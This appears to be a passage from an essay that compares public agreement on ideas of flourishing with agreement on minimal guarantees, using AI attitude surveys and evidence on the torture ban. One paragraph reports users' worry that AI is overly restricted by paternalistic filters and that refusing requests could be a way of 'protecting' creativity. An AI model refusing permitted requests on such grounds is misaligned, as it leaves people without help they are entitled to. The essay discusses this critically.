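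People who chose the happy life are not necessarily hedonists. *True Happiness* (2017), by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, reports experiments in which people were less willing to call someone happy if that person lived immorally, even when the person felt just as good as someone who lived well. In ordinary use, calling someone happy seems to involve some judgement about how they live. A survey can therefore find wide support for happiness among people who disagree about whether anyone in the pleasure world is happy.

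Surveys that let people answer in their own words show more variety. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 wealthy countries and territories what makes life meaningful. Family came first in 14 of the 17. South Koreans most often mentioned material well-being, Spaniards health, and people in Taiwan their society. Religion came up in 15% of American answers but no more than 5% anywhere else. Even among rich societies, people name largely the same things but differ in their priorities.

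To learn people's priorities in detail, researchers have to make them trade one good for another. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that gave more of some good things and less of others. Respondents put great weight on family, health, security, freedom, living by their values, happiness and satisfaction with life. These are averages for one country, though, and an average can completely hide people like Oskar.

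The largest project in this field is the Global Flourishing Study, whose first main results appeared in 2025. It has data from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, with plans to survey them every year for five years. Its index covers happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Of the countries studied, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, although Japan is far richer and its people live much longer.

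This is excellent evidence about how people rate their own lives, but very weak evidence about whether they agree on what flourishing is. The researchers chose the six areas, and participants only rated themselves in each. Differences in how modestly people answer may also explain some of the gap between Indonesia and Japan. A guarantee based on this index would treat Japan as the most urgent case, and probably few Japanese or Indonesians would accept that.

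### What people want and fear from AI

Surveys about AI usually cover particular goods that people might lose rather than theories of well-being. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 American adults how AI would affect certain human abilities. It found that 53% expected people to get worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected them to get better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%.

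In December 2025 a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 22% worried about losing autonomy, for example by becoming passive while machines decide. Users also worried about people's minds weakening from lack of use (16%), loss of meaning or creative work (12%), and loneliness or dependence on AI (11%). Users could name several worries, so these groups overlap.

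Only 7% mentioned existential risk. People's worries depend on how likely they think something is as well as how bad it would be, and someone who never mentions extinction probably still opposes it. So the low figure doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that people agree more easily about disasters than about flourishing.

The interviewer also asked people what AI would do for them if they had a magic wand. The most common answer, at 19%, was to help them do better work, mostly by taking over the routine parts. Another 11% wanted time for family, friends and leisure, 8% wanted to learn, and 6% wanted to create things. One German complained that AI should be doing the housework "so I can paint and write poetry". Pleasure was not among the nine categories of hopes, although few people would think to ask a chatbot for it. On this evidence, users want machines to take over the drudgery and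 leave them the interesting work, which is not what happens in the idle world.

Priorities varied by region here too. East Asians worried more than average about weakening minds (18%) and loss of meaning (13%) and less about governance and surveillance, while North Americans worried more about governance. All the participants were active users of Claude, so the sample mostly excluded people who find AI useless or repellent.

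In the interviews, the worry that AI is too restricted, for instance by paternalistic filters, was as common as the worry about meaning and creativity (12% each). This is a warning for anyone who hopes to build a thick guarantee into AI systems, because people who fear for human creativity may not want a machine to protect it by refusing their requests.

Anthropic (2026) also published a more representative poll, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. It found that 56% were at least somewhat worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, second only to the 64% who were worried about jobs. In the interviews, 16% raised a similar fear. The two samples were very different, but so were the questions. The poll gave people a list of 20 harms, while the interviews let them raise their own. People readily agree with a worry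 someone else has worded, so a poll can make a clause about flourishing look more popular than it would be in an open debate.

Much of this fear is also about the future. Only about a fifth of those who worried about depending on AI said that losing it the next day would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. The people most at risk of dependence may therefore be among the least likely to ask for protection from it, as a critic of the pleasure world would predict.

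Support for enforcement was narrower. While 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, a majority wanted it to play more than a minimal role in only two of eight areas, privacy and child safety. A thin floor could cover both. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI, and 20% trusted international bodies, which would presumably have to enforce a worldwide guarantee. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%.

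### Is agreement on thin clauses any stronger?

Minimal guarantees may not attract more agreement than ideas of flourishing at every level. The ban on torture probably has the strongest claim to wide agreement. More than 170 states have joined the UN Convention against Torture (1984), which allows no exceptions, even in war, and few governments defend torture openly.

Yet people disagree about what counts as torture. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Much of what American interrogators did in the following years was torture by most other people's definition.

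Even on torture, people agree much more about the ban than about whether it should take priority over safety. In a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, published by Amnesty International in 2014, 82% wanted clear laws against torture, but 36% thought torture was sometimes necessary and acceptable to gain information that might protect the public. That share was 74% in China and India and 12% in Greece.

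Enforcement is weaker still. Amnesty reported in the same year that it had evidence of torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway found in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) that countries that had ratified the torture convention did not generally behave better than those that had not. But the political scientist Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that ratification did reduce torture in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, where citizens had a reason to use the treaty and some chance of winning in court.

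Governments disagree about other thin clauses even in their stated positions. The specimen floor promises everyone enough to live on, and the Covenant contains a similar right to food, clothing and housing. In 2021, 186 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the right to food, and the United States and Israel voted against it. Stated support for the "fullest potential" of children is thus about as wide as it is for the right to food.

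The larger difference is in enforcement. A prisoner's injuries can be evidence of torture, whatever the person examining them believes about the good life. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, at Spain's request, and Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Britain had joined the convention. The government eventually let him go home because it judged him too ill to stand trial. But the judges could say what he had allegedly done wrong without first agreeing on why it was wrong. If a prosecutor accused a government of failing to develop its citizens' personalities to the full, the judges would first have to decide what a fully developed personality is.
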